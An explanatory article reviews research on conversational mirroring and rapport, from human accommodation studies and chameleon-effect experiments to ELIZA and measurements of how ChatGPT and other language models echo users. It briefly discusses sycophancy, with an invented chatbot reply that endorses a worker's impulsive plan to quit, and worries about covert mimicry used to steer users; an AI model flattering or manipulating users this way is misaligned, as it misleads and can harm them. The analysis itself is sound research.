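# Mirroring and rapport-building by chatbots, and whether they manipulate users

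## What mirroring and rapport are

Mirroring is copying features of a conversation partner's behaviour, such as their words, pace, mood or opinions. People usually do it without planning to. Chatbots do something similar. Most widely used chatbots run on large language models, systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever they receive. Between people, mirroring is associated with liking, trust and rapport (the feeling of being in tune with someone). This raises the worry that a chatbot that echoes its users might gain trust it does not deserve, which could then be used to steer them. The worry involves three questions that may well have different answers: whether chatbots mirror, whether mirroring makes people like or trust them, and whether it changes what people believe or do.

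### Four levels of mirroring

In an invented exchange, an office worker tells a chatbot, "ugh, he dumped another deck on me. this place is a circus, honestly might just quit tmrw". The chatbot answers, "ugh, another deck? that's so draining. it really is a circus, and honestly quitting tmrw sounds right".

The reply mirrors her words, using "deck" rather than "slides" or "presentation" and keeping "circus" for the office. It also mirrors her style, or how she writes, with no capitals, short loose clauses and the clipped "tmrw". Researchers often measure style through function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. *Navigating the Synchrony-Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (2025) gives the usual reason, that people choose these words without attending to them, so the words reflect a way of thinking more than a topic. The reply's tone matches her weary exasperation, whether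 or not the software feels anything. The reply also mirrors her views that the office is absurd and that she would be right to leave tomorrow. It could have mirrored these views without saying that it agreed, for instance by drafting a resignation letter as though she had already decided.

A chatbot can easily mirror a user at some of these levels and not others. If it had written "ugh, another deck? i get why it feels like a circus, but quitting tmrw with nothing lined up looks like a mistake", it would have mirrored her words, style and mood but not her view. If it had written "Your employer's conduct is unreasonable, and immediate resignation would be justified", it would have mirrored only her view. Someone counting repeated words would score the first reply as strong mirroring and the second as hardly any, although the second is more likely to lead her to quit and lose her salary.

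People's mirroring is just as uneven. Giles, Coupland and Coupland (1991), in *Communication, context, and consequence*, describe French Canadian shoppers in 1970s Montreal who rebuffed English-speaking shop assistants in the assistants' own language, using fluent English to ask for a French speaker instead. *Mind the Style* (2026), which deals with how people adapt to a chatbot's writing style, likewise describes this adaptation as often selective, with people picking up particular features and leaving the rest of their style alone. So a finding about one level of mirroring does not carry over to another. The distinction matters most for views, because reusing the word "deck" may only be a way of being clear, while mirroring views shades into sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant.

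### Why people converge

Two theories dominate the explanation of why speakers grow more alike. One is about motives and the other is about memory.

Communication accommodation theory grew out of work on accents and bilingual speech that the social psychologist Howard Giles began in the early 1970s. Its central idea is that people manage social distance through the way they talk. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Ogay, 2007) distinguishes convergence (becoming more like the partner) from divergence (emphasising differences) and maintenance (carrying on as before). Speakers converge partly to win approval, on the premise that people like those who resemble them, and partly to be understood, since a common way of talking makes each party more predictable to the other. The two motives can be separated in practice. *When You Can't Accommodate* examines doctors who lacked the language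 skills to adapt their speech in the ordinary way. They switched languages, sought help from a third person, used technological tools and apologised, and many of these moves served social connection as well as comprehension.

Diverging from another person's way of speaking marks distance from them. In an experiment that Giles and colleagues recount, a very English-sounding interviewer asked people learning Welsh in a language laboratory why they bothered with a "dying language with a dismal future". Their Welsh accents broadened as they answered, and some used Welsh words in their English replies. One woman said nothing for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone.

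The desire for approval does not explain every case of convergence, as Giles and colleagues concede. They cite research from Thailand in which local people in the service trades often became proficient in tourists' languages, while many tourists made little effort to learn the local language. The people who converged were those whose living depended on it. Convergence for gain is therefore an old human practice, which a commercial chatbot would continue by adapting to its customers.

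Convergence does not always please listeners. Giles and Ogay stress that listeners judge it by the motive they attribute to the speaker. Students may find it condescending when a professor speaks colloquially with them, and people sometimes distrust a foreigner's native-like fluency because they see it as an attempt at control. Speakers can also adjust too much. Some nurses in homes for the elderly used baby talk with residents regardless of how capable the residents were. The more capable residents found it demeaning, while some of the frailer ones found it comforting. In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Gardikiotis (2025) include this in the theory's current principles, which hold that accommodation improves rapport and understanding when it is well judged and harms them when it is badly judged.

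What a speaker measurably does, what the speaker intends and what the listener perceives can all differ. Giles and Ogay give the example of a norm in Spain under which people were to speak Catalan only with other Catalans. Castilian speakers who tried to speak Catalan often got an answer in Castilian. By objective measures the Catalans had converged, but they meant to keep the Castilian speakers at a distance, and the Castilian speakers felt it. With a chatbot, researchers can measure behavior by counting echoed words in a transcript, and perception by giving users a questionnaire. Intention has no obvious counterpart in the software, unless one looks for it in the people who built and trained it.

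The interactive alignment model explains convergence without assuming that speakers have a motive for it. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) argue that convergence comes from priming. Hearing an expression activates a mental representation of it, which is then more likely to shape what the hearer says next. They say this process is automatic and almost effortless. One of their examples is hard to explain as a bid for approval. In a Dutch study, people who heard the equivalent of "What time do you close?" tended to answer "Five o'clock", while those who heard "At what time do you close?" tended to answer "At five o'clock".

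Speakers also tend to copy each other's grammar. In one experiment, an accomplice of the researchers described pictures from a script, saying that a cowboy was either "offering the banana to the robber" or "offering the robber the banana". Participants then described other pictures and tended to use the construction they had just heard, considerably more so when their picture called for the same verb. Pickering and Garrod take this as a sign that alignment spreads between levels, so that shared words encourage shared grammar and both encourage a shared understanding of the situation under discussion. For example, when pairs of players described positions in a maze, some pairs treated the maze as a set of shapes ("upside down T shape") and others as a network of paths, but both members of a pair came to describe it the same way.

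Pickering and Garrod say explicitly that people can share a picture of a situation without sharing an opinion about it. Two people arguing over whether the Conservatives or Labour should govern Britain must agree on what those names refer to, and roughly on what the parties stand for, before they can disagree about their merits. A player might lie about where he is in the maze while using his partner's way of describing it. Priming therefore explains the mirroring of words and grammar well, but the mirroring of views poorly.

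Critics immediately objected to the claim that alignment is automatic. In *Dialogue processing*, Shintel and Nusbaum (2004) argued that even the most basic processes of speech perception draw on limited mental resources, so alignment very likely does too. Pickering and Garrod replied in *The interactive-alignment model*, where they clarified what they meant by "automatic" and still maintained that speakers seldom need to model the other person's mind.

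Lexical entrainment is the adoption of a partner's word for a thing when other words were available. After a few exchanges, for example, both people say "the deck" and neither goes back to "slides". Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark proposed in 1996 that the partners have formed a conceptual pact, a temporary and usually unspoken agreement to think of the thing in a certain way. *When conceptual pacts are broken* (Metzing and Brennan, 2003) tested whether the name is tied to the partner, as this proposal implies. When a familiar object suddenly got a new name, listeners had more trouble understanding it from the partner who had established the old name than from someone with whom they had no such agreement. This difference is hard to explain if entrainment depends only on which word is freshest in memory, because then it should not matter who is speaking.

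How much people mirror a partner also depends on what they believe about that partner. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) review experiments in which people reused the words of a child or a non-native speaker more than those of a native adult, apparently to make sure they were understood. People also reused a computer's words more when its start-up screen described it as basic rather than advanced, although both versions behaved identically. Wu and Cai doubt that this extends to today's language models, which few people think are bad at language. But in experiments on needless detail, such as writing "the blue square" when the screen shows only one square, people copied their partner's habit about as much whether they thought the partner was a human or a machine.

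Both theories are probably right about different features, with priming producing much of the routine mirroring and speakers' beliefs and aims adjusting it. That adjustment is probably greater in the choice of a name than in habits nobody notices. If so, mirroring alone is weak evidence that a speaker wants to please, let alone manipulate, though a listener may still take it as a sign of goodwill.

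### Rapport, trust, persuasion and manipulation

*The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) gives the standard account of rapport. It describes rapport as a combination of mutual attentiveness (each person is absorbed in the other), positivity (warmth and friendliness) and coordination (the two respond to each other in sync). Attentiveness and coordination are not enough without positivity, since two people in a furious argument can have both. The paper also proposes that the importance of each component changes as a relationship develops.

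*Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction, points out that rapport in this sense belongs to a pair, not to either member. Most rapport scales nevertheless rely on the participants' own reports. With a chatbot, only the user can be asked, so "rapport" in such research usually means how the user felt. A newer scale lets an outside observer rate the interaction, which helps a little, but an observer cannot supply the chatbot's half of the relationship.

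A measure of rapport can also include mirroring itself. *Development and Validation of Engagement and Rapport Scales for Evaluating User Experience* (2025), which concerns dialogue systems, describes coordination, a part of rapport, as a sense of synchrony that arises when speakers echo one another. If a researcher scored rapport that way and found that an echoing chatbot produced more of it, the result would be partly true by definition. Researchers therefore need to measure mirroring from the text of the conversation and measure warmth separately.

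Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something when being wrong would have bad consequences. It differs from liking, since a person can enjoy someone's company without trusting them with money. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. A working definition of manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement rather than informing it, though philosophers have proposed more exact tests.

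### The chain from mirroring to manipulation

The worry is that a chatbot's mirroring makes users feel rapport with it, that this rapport leads them to trust it, and that this trust leads them to go against their own judgement or interest.

The chain is plausible. Giles and Gardikiotis list, among the developments of accommodation theory, the idea that accommodation works indirectly, through things like trust. Designers of adaptive chatbots often rely on the early links. *Navigating the Synchrony-Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* states the assumption that users will respond with warmth, trust and engagement to an agent that can reproduce human style matching, and adds that people may judge accommodation harshly if it seems insincere. But this assumption comes from research on people, and each link needs its own evidence.

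Mirroring can fail to build rapport because the user does not notice it, or notices and dislikes it. Rapport can also lead to mirroring. Giles and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs who already believed they had similar attitudes and personalities matched each other's pauses more closely than pairs who did not. So if the warm conversations in a set of transcripts contain more mirroring, the warmth may have come first. To separate cause from effect, researchers need an experiment in which they set the amount of mirroring.

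Rapport may not produce trust, and trust may not change anyone's mind. In *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, Buckley McMahon (2026) had participants hold short debates with chatbots that either matched or deliberately mismatched their way of writing. The study measured trust with a questionnaire and persuasion by how far participants' opinions shifted on a 100-point scale. On average, participants reported more trust in the chatbot that matched them, but their opinions moved further towards the position of the one that did not. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this bachelor's thesis cannot establish that trust and persuasion move in opposite directions, but it illustrates why a trust score should not be used to measure influence.

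Even if mirroring affects rapport, rapport affects trust and trust affects opinion, mirroring may have only a slight effect on opinion. Suppose each of the three effects has a standardised size of 0.3, which is respectable in psychology. In a simple linear model with no other causal paths, the effect of mirroring on opinion is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. An experiment large enough to detect any one of the three effects could easily miss the effect of mirroring on opinion.

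Mirroring may also influence users without building rapport. A user who reads her own opinion restated in fluent prose might become surer of it without feeling any warmth towards the chatbot, so evidence against influence through rapport would not rule out influence from mirroring views. This is another reason to keep the four levels separate. Matching a user's punctuation is unlikely to affect her opinion except through her impression of the chatbot, whereas repeating her view can affect it directly.

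The last link differs from the others because a change of mind is not in itself a harm. If a chatbot adopts a patient's plain way of talking and this helps him understand why he should finish his antibiotics, it has persuaded him by informing him. To show manipulation, a researcher would need to know what persuaded the person and whether it bypassed their judgement, and a shift on an opinion scale measures neither. It also matters whether the user knew about the adaptation. Giles and Gardikiotis draw on a distinction between customisation, in which users choose the features that suit them, and personalisation, in which the system adapts to them through technical decisions they may never see. If the office worker had asked her chatbot for a casual tone, she would know why it wrote "tmrw", but she might still mistake its agreement about her job for an independent opinion.

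## Experiments on mirroring between people and by earlier machines

Until the late 1990s, most of the evidence that mirroring builds rapport came from observing natural interactions. For example, students who matched their teacher's posture tended to report more rapport in the class. Such evidence cannot separate cause from effect, so psychologists began running experiments in which they controlled who copied whom.

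### The chameleon effect

The psychologists Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. They used the term "chameleon effect" for people's tendency to unintentionally copy the postures and mannerisms of those around them. In their first experiment, 35 students took turns describing photographs with two strangers, both accomplices of the researchers. One accomplice kept rubbing their face and the other kept shaking a foot. The students rubbed their faces more with the first accomplice and shook their feet somewhat more with the second. They also smiled about three times as often with an accomplice who smiled. Afterwards, none of the students mentioned noticing the rubbing or shaking.

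The second experiment reversed the roles. Accomplices copied the posture and movements of 37 students and sat in a relaxed, neutral position with another 35. On a nine-point scale, students rated the accomplice's likability at 6.62 if she had copied them and 5.91 if she had not, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. Students who were copied also thought the conversation had gone more smoothly, but that difference barely reached statistical significance.

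The accomplices had to know whom they were copying, so they may have unintentionally been a little warmer towards those students. Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues (2020) point out another problem in *The Reverse Chameleon Effect*. If people copy each other all the time, an accomplice who refrains from copying has to suppress a habit and may seem stiff as a result. The experiment then compares extra mirroring with unnaturally little, and some of the apparent benefit of mirroring may come from students reacting badly to its absence. This matters when applying the results to chatbots, because a chatbot that writes in its standard style is not suppressing anything.

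### Repeating people's words

A text chatbot has no posture, so experiments on words are more relevant to it. In the most famous one, *Mimicry for money* (van Baaren and colleagues, 2003), a waitress received larger tips when she repeated customers' orders back to them word for word than when she did not mimic them. Loose Wire Blog's *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003), which relays a report in Nature, adds that this took place in an American-style restaurant in the southern Netherlands, and that the customers she did not mimic heard something like "Coming right up!". It says the average tip almost doubled, to nearly three guilders, or about $1.20. Time puts the increase at 70%, but by either figure it was about half a dollar.

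Two features make this experiment better than its size suggests. The servers made sure that customers whose orders weren't repeated still knew their orders had been taken, in one version by writing the order down in front of them. This matters because repeating an order also shows the customer that the waitress got it right, which might be worth a tip in itself. A second experiment measured the average tip beforehand. Tips after repetition were larger than this baseline, so the effect was not just customers punishing a waitress who seemed curt.

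Later field experiments mostly agree, though some have weaker controls. Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues (2023), in *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management*, began with 46 people who had come to a grocery store's service desk to complain. The clerk either repeated nearly all of the customer's complaint back or gave short replies such as "yes", "clear" and "done". Customers who heard their own words rated the clerk and the store 6.30 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.47 for the others, a large effect of 0.89 standard deviations. Both kinds of reply signalled that the clerk had understood, but only repetition let customers check what she had understood. A fairer comparison would have been with a clerk who restated the complaint in her own words.

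Kulesza and colleagues also describe an experiment in an electronics shop in which mirroring came closer to steering people. When a customer asked for help buying an MP3 player, the salesperson answered either "Of course I can help you buy an MP3 player" or "Of course". Customers who heard their request repeated were likely to spend more, especially on whatever the salesperson recommended. This suggests that mirroring can affect what people do, at least when they have already come to buy something.

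Mirroring may make people more generous without making them trust the person who mirrors them. *The spillover effect of mimicry* reports two field experiments, with a total of 460 people, in which an experimenter either repeated people's words or behaved naturally. People whose words the experimenter repeated were more helpful to someone else. If mirroring simply puts people in a generous mood, a bigger tip is poor evidence that they have come to trust the waitress.

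### Mirroring in typed negotiations

Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2020), in *When Asking “What” and “How” Helps You Win*, tested verbal mirroring in instant messages, so their experiment is one of the closest human parallels to a chat with a machine. They put 84 students into pairs, one playing a recruiter and the other a job candidate. Each pair had half an hour to agree on eight issues, such as salary, bonus and location, and each possible outcome earned each side a set number of points. The candidate cared more about the bonus and the recruiter more about holidays, so a pair could raise its combined score by discovering this and trading one for the other. The researchers told both students in a third of the pairs to mimic their partner's words, only one student in another third, and neither in the rest.

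Pairs in which both students mimicked earned an average of 10,800 points between them, compared with 9,050 when only one did and 6,909 when neither did. Students also felt more rapport with a partner who mimicked them. Among students who did not mimic, those whose partner did rated their rapport at an average of 16.8 on a scale from 3 to 21, compared with 12.3 for those whose partner did not. Liking and trust did not differ significantly.

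In the statistical analysis, the extra points were explained by the matching of question words such as "how" and "what", not by rapport. This is probably because a student who answers questions with more questions finds out what the other side wants. If so, mirroring helped these pairs by getting them to exchange information, which is far from manipulation.

The result needs some caution because the comparison of points leaves out ten pairs who failed to settle all eight issues. In six of them, both students had been told to mimic. The failure rates did not differ significantly, but leaving out the failures makes the group that had most of them look better. The mimics were also told that good rapport was key to a good deal, so they may have been friendlier in other ways.

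### Style matching between couples

Other researchers have looked for mirroring in ordinary conversation without telling anyone to do it. Their usual measure is language style matching, or LSM, which compares how often two people use function words. For each of nine categories, such as articles or personal pronouns, the score is

LSM = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂ + 0.0001)

where p₁ and p₂ are the percentages of each speaker's words that fall into the category. The tiny constant prevents division by zero. The average over the nine categories gives a score between 0 and 1.

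Ireland and colleagues (2011) applied this measure to 40 four-minute speed dates between students. In a short extract from a date between two people who wanted to meet again, auxiliary verbs such as "be" and "have" made up 10.53% of one person's words and 11.11% of the other's, a score of 0.97 for that category. In an extract from a pair who did not want to meet again, the figures were 15.09% and 7.50%, a score of 0.66. Across all the dates, both people wanted further contact in 33.3% of pairs with above-median scores, compared with 9.1% of the rest. In a second study, 86 couples provided ten days of their instant messages. Three months later, 76.7% of couples with above-median scores were still together, compared with 53.5% of the others.

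These figures do not support their popular use as dating advice. The speed-dating percentages correspond to 6 of 18 pairs and 2 of 22, so the finding depends on eight couples. The data are also correlational, as Ireland and colleagues acknowledge, and they suspect that matching and interest reinforce each other. The score cannot show who adapted to whom, or whether anyone adapted at all, because two people who already talked alike would also score high. Language Log's *Little words*, a linguist's commentary on the research, adds that such links are weak in absolute terms and that the score may reflect how evenly the two people share the conversation.

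Style matching was almost unrelated to how similar the speed daters felt to each other (a correlation of 0.06) or how satisfied the couples were (0.11). The dating advice ignored this result, which is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that mirroring creates a feeling of closeness. Style matching doesn't always go with success either. Muir and colleagues cite research in which police interrogations with more style matching produced more confessions, and other research in which it made agreement less likely in negotiations by instant message. Two people may match each other's style because they are paying close attention to each other, whether they are getting along or quarrelling.

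### ELIZA

ELIZA, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, was the first machine famous for echoing people. Its best-known script used very simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist who mostly reflects a patient's remarks back. The program searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped "I" for "you" and "my" for "your", and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. For example, a rule for "I am" could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and "my boyfriend made me come here" came back as "Your boyfriend made you come here". When the program found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

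Weizenbaum had his program ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can hold a conversation without knowing anything about its subject. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Users likewise read an understanding into the program's replies that it didn't have.

Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In a book ten years later, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He was dismayed by how quickly people became emotionally involved with ELIZA, and by psychiatrists who thought such a program might develop into an automatic form of treatment.

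These are anecdotes, and nobody tested whether the secretary would have reacted the same way to a version of ELIZA that did not echo her. The program also kept producing questions and never turned the conversation to itself, and either feature might have drawn people in without any mirroring. But the stories do show that people can respond socially to a machine even when they know it is one.

### Digital chameleons

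Almost forty years later, virtual reality made it possible to test mirroring by a machine properly. In *Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) had a computer-controlled agent present an argument while it copied the listener's head movements with a four-second delay. According to Jarrett (2005), in *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too*, sixty-nine students wore a headset that showed the agent's head and shoulders, and the agent spoke for 195 seconds in favour of a proposed campus security policy. For half of the students, it copied their own movements. For the others, it replayed the previous student's movements, which looked just as natural but were unrelated to their own. Using software deals with both objections to human accomplices, since it cannot accidentally be friendlier to one group and has no habit to suppress.

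Students found the agent more persuasive and more likable when it copied them. They knew it was not human, and most did not notice the copying. According to *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005), students whom the agent did not copy sometimes turned their heads so far that they could no longer see it, while those it copied on average did not. The copying may therefore have worked partly by holding students' attention, so that they took in more of the argument.

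Kulesza and colleagues describe similar findings from face-to-face experiments. In one, participants made a choice and then discussed it with two accomplices, one who agreed with it and one who disagreed. Participants found an accomplice more persuasive if that person copied their gestures, but people can call someone persuasive without changing their own minds. In a 1969 experiment, people whose gestures an accomplice had copied did not like him more than others did, but they thought he was better informed and his ideas were sounder.

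Jarrett quotes Bailenson and Yee's warning that programs that mimic their users might become common, including in online chat rooms, and that designers might make the mimicry as subtle or as obvious as they wished. The subtlety matters because the researchers excluded from their analysis the eight of 69 students who noticed the mimicry.

In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) ran a simplified Turing test in which people had to tell another human from a computer agent using a single dimension of movement. Participants did significantly worse than chance when the agent copied them; that is, they tended to take their own copied movements as a sign of a human. In a second experiment, people were more likely to notice an agent that copied their head movements as a mirror would than one that copied them in other ways.

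Researchers usually exclude participants who notice the mirroring, so their results apply to mirroring that goes unnoticed. These results cannot show how users would react on average, because some users notice the mirroring and may resent it.

### Failed and mixed replications

Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, set out to build on Bailenson and Yee's method but came to doubt the effect. In their first study, participants described photographs with two virtual women, one of whom copied their head and torso movements after one or three seconds. The copying was noticed by 11 of the 36 people in the one-second condition and one of the 26 in the three-second condition. The other 50 reported slightly more rapport with the woman who copied them (0.69 against 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their ratings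 of trust, similarity and smoothness did not differ significantly between the two.

Hale and Hamilton registered the analysis for their second study in advance, so that they could not pick whichever comparison came out best. Forty people from Europe and East Asia each met four virtual characters, two of whom copied them. This time copying had no significant effect on rapport, liking or trust. It also did not affect behaviour in a virtual maze, where participants could approach a character and follow its advice. They followed the advice on about 63% of trials, whether or not the character had copied them.

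Hale and Hamilton trust the second study more and conclude that the first may have been a false positive, but the numerical results are more evenly balanced. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, favoured an effect on rapport by about three to one in the first study and no effect by nearly four to one in the second. Ratings in the second study were also slightly higher for the characters who copied. Together, the results fit a very small effect about as well as no effect.

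Other researchers using virtual characters had similar trouble. Hale and Hamilton describe work in which the same copying program raised liking and trust for one character but not for another. In a separate review of the whole field, Hale and Hamilton (2016) write that effects such as liking are fragile and vary with the context and the person.

Copying people's movements may make them rate the copier lower if it is done badly. Casasanto and colleagues had 117 Dutch speakers chat about groceries with a virtual man called VIRTUO. With some participants, VIRTUO moved his head as a mirror image would. With others he copied them "anatomically", turning to his own right when they turned to theirs, so they saw him move the opposite way. He did not copy a third group, who saw him replay someone else's movements. Participants rated VIRTUO lower after anatomical copying than after no copying. They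 rated him highest after mirror-image copying, but not significantly higher than after no copying, although some follow-up analyses were more favourable. No one reported noticing either kind of copying. The evidence for the lower ratings is one borderline comparison (p = 0.04), but if the effect is real, people can dislike badly executed mirroring without knowing why.

The record for human accomplices is no tidier:

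- FORRT's *The chameleon effect*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Chartrand and Bargh's work, from 2022. People copied smiles but not foot-shaking or face-rubbing.
- *The affiliative consequences of same race and cross race mimicry* could not conclusively replicate the effect on liking. In one condition, the effect depended on whether the accomplice was of the participant's own race.
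- In *Experiences of mimicry in eating disorders* (2022), participants liked the accomplice less if she had mimicked them. The reported p-value of 0.034 looks one-sided, though, and an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.07.
- *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness* (2023) compared mimicry with "anti-mimicry" in 180 women. How empathetic a woman was mattered more for how close she felt to the accomplice, and for how much she helped and donated, than whether the accomplice had mimicked her.

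Differences in the control groups may explain some of this disagreement. Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues (2024) note in *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research* that little research has examined whether the accomplice's behaviour in the control group affects the results.

Chance probably explains some of it too. An experiment needs about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations between them. Chartrand and Bargh had about 36 in each group, Casasanto and colleagues about 39, and Bailenson and Yee about 30. With groups that small, a modest real effect will often go undetected, and when it does reach statistical significance, it will look bigger than it is.

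### From gestures to text

From these experiments, one can reasonably predict at most that a chatbot that mirrors its users' words and style will be slightly more likable on average, with some users indifferent and some put off. There is less reason to expect users to trust it more. Muir and colleagues measured trust between students typing to each other, Hale and Hamilton measured trust towards virtual characters on a screen, and neither team found a reliable change. The evidence that mirroring changes behaviour comes mainly from shops and restaurants, where the sums were small and people had already decided to spend money.

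Even this prediction has little direct evidence behind it, because most of the experiments concern movement. A copied nod is over in a second, but a chat stays on the screen, where a user can see her own phrase just above the reply that repeats it. She might soon be annoyed by a chatbot that repeated her words wholesale, as the waitress did. She probably wouldn't notice if it matched only her use of function words, since Ireland and colleagues report that both speakers and trained observers miss this kind of matching between people. It is uncertain whether she would like the chatbot any better for it, because style matching was only loosely related to people's feelings in the couples.

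The laboratory conversations also lasted only minutes and involved strangers, while people may return to the same chatbot for months. Single conversations cannot show whether a small effect would build up over that time or wear off as the mirroring becomes obvious.

These experiments also provide little evidence about chatbots that mirror users' views, because neither Bailenson and Yee's agent nor the waitress repeated anyone's opinions back to them. The agent copied the students' head movements while arguing for a policy that someone else had chosen, and the waitress repeated orders without giving an opinion on the food. The experiments are relevant to whether a chatbot could win people over to its own position by copying their manner.

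## How much chatbots echo their users in recorded conversations

Researchers can check directly whether chatbots mirror their users, because several large collections of chat transcripts are public. By one common measure, chatbots echo their users more than people echo each other, but by another, they match their users' style less than people do. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from how the two measures are calculated.

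### Two measures of convergence

One measure is language style matching (LSM), which the speed-dating research used. It takes the difference between two speakers' rates of using a class of words, divides it by the sum of those rates, and subtracts the result from 1. If pronouns make up 12% of a user's words and 9% of the chatbot's, the score is 1 − 3/21, or 0.86. As with the speed-dating couples, the score can't show who adapted to whom.

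The other measure has a direction. It is the probability that a reply contains some feature when the previous turn contained it, minus the probability that a reply contains it at all:

score = P(reply has it | previous turn had it) − P(reply has it)

If 40% of a chatbot's replies to messages containing a negation also contain one, compared with 25% of all its replies, the score is 0.15. A score of zero means the user's wording makes no difference to the chatbot's.

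The same chatbot can score high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose negations make up 1% of one user's words and 4% of another's, and the chatbot uses 0.2% with the first and 0.8% with the second. Its use of negations rises in proportion to the user's, but its LSM is only 0.33 with each of them because it uses far fewer negations than either.

### ChatGPT's replies in eight languages

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) makes the most extensive use of the directional score on real chats. Blevins scored up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, taken from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. For comparison, Blevins also scored two collections of English conversations between people: DailyDialog, which contains everyday dialogues from websites for English learners, and an archive of technical-support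 chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The scores were based on nine classes of function words and the 100 most common nouns in each collection.

| Who is replying (English) | Function words | Nouns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT to its users | .068 | .442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
| People in DailyDialog | .036 | .132 |
| People asking for help with Ubuntu | .022 | .104 |
| People giving help with Ubuntu | .020 | .103 |

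ChatGPT echoed its users more than they echoed it in all eight languages, scoring roughly two to three times as high as they did on function words and three to four times as high on nouns. Blevins concludes that ChatGPT over-converges, meaning that it matches its partner's language more than people do in comparable conversations.

For function words, this conclusion depends heavily on negations. ChatGPT scored .213 on them, while the people in DailyDialog and Ubuntu scored about zero. Without negations, ChatGPT's average falls to about .050, compared with .041 for DailyDialog and .023 for Ubuntu. The people in DailyDialog scored higher than ChatGPT on articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many"). ChatGPT's high score on negations may simply come from answering the user's question. If a user writes that a program does not start, a useful reply will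 probably discuss why it does not start.

The gap for nouns is much larger, and no single word class explains it. But repeated nouns are the weakest evidence of mirroring.

### Why long replies score high

A reply that stays on the subject will repeat nouns even if the writer isn't adapting to anyone. Blevins tried to limit this by keeping only nouns with at least one synonym, where a suitable dictionary existed, so that each noun would reflect a choice. But the English list includes "code", "file", "user" and "function". If a programmer asks why a function fails, the answer will almost certainly call it a function too.

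People stay on the subject too, so topic alone doesn't explain why ChatGPT scores higher than they do, but length might. Judging by the sizes of the collections, a message and its reply together average about 430 words and punctuation marks in the English ChatGPT records, about 40 in the Ubuntu chats and about 28 in DailyDialog. A reply of several hundred words will probably include most of the obvious vocabulary of its subject, while a 20-word reply has little room to repeat anything.

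Message length can also produce the gap between ChatGPT and its users. Suppose a fifth of all exchanges concern software, and in those exchanges ChatGPT's long replies always contain the word "code" while the users' short messages contain it half the time. Neither uses the word in other exchanges. ChatGPT then scores 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, on this word, and the users score 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. ChatGPT seems to converge twice as much as its users, although neither side has adapted to the other. In general, if the link between two speakers' use of a word is equally strong in both directions, whoever uses the word more often gets the higher score. The Ubuntu figures fit this explanation, since both sides typed short messages and their scores were almost identical.

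ChatGPT may well still mirror its users, for example by using a user's word "deck" instead of its usual "slides", and such cases would raise its noun score. But the score also includes the much larger number of nouns that ChatGPT repeats just to stay on topic. To separate the two, a researcher would have to look only at things with two common names and count how often the chatbot switched to the user's.

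### Models in place of people

One way to make the comparison fairer is to put a model and a person in the same position. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took existing dialogues between two people and had a model write one speaker's turns from the sixth turn onward, so they could compare each of its replies with what the person had said at that point. The dialogues came from DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews. They limited replies to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), which controls length better than in the ChatGPT records.

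The researchers tested 16 models from the Llama and Gemma families, half of them raw and half instruction-tuned. A raw model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one was trained further on examples of requests and good answers so that it behaves like an assistant. Testing each model on three sets of dialogues gave 48 combinations. In 38 of them, the model reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the person had. In 30, it matched the length of the previous turn more closely than the person had. The result was weaker for function words, where the model matched the previous turn more closely than the person had in 5 to 27 of the 48 combinations, depending on the class of word.

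Instruction-tuned models generally converged less than raw ones, which often brought them closer to the human level. Most people talk to tuned models, so few use the models that over-converged most in this experiment. The exception was proper nouns, which tuned models repeated from the previous turn more than people did, while raw models stayed near the human level.

Some of the apparent convergence in this experiment was probably an artefact. The largest raw Llama model seemed to over-converge on quantifiers, but it used them less than people did, and about as often whether or not the previous turn contained one. Blevins and colleagues therefore think its high score came at least partly from using few quantifiers, since LSM counts two turns without any as a perfect match. Tuned Gemma models, by contrast, used so many conjunctions that they seemed to under-converge.

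Like people, the models also tended to resemble the earlier turns of the speaker they had replaced more than those of the speaker they were answering. A system geared towards pleasing its partner would presumably do the reverse. However, the task may have encouraged this pattern, because the models were told to continue a conversation already under way, which is not how people normally use a chatbot.

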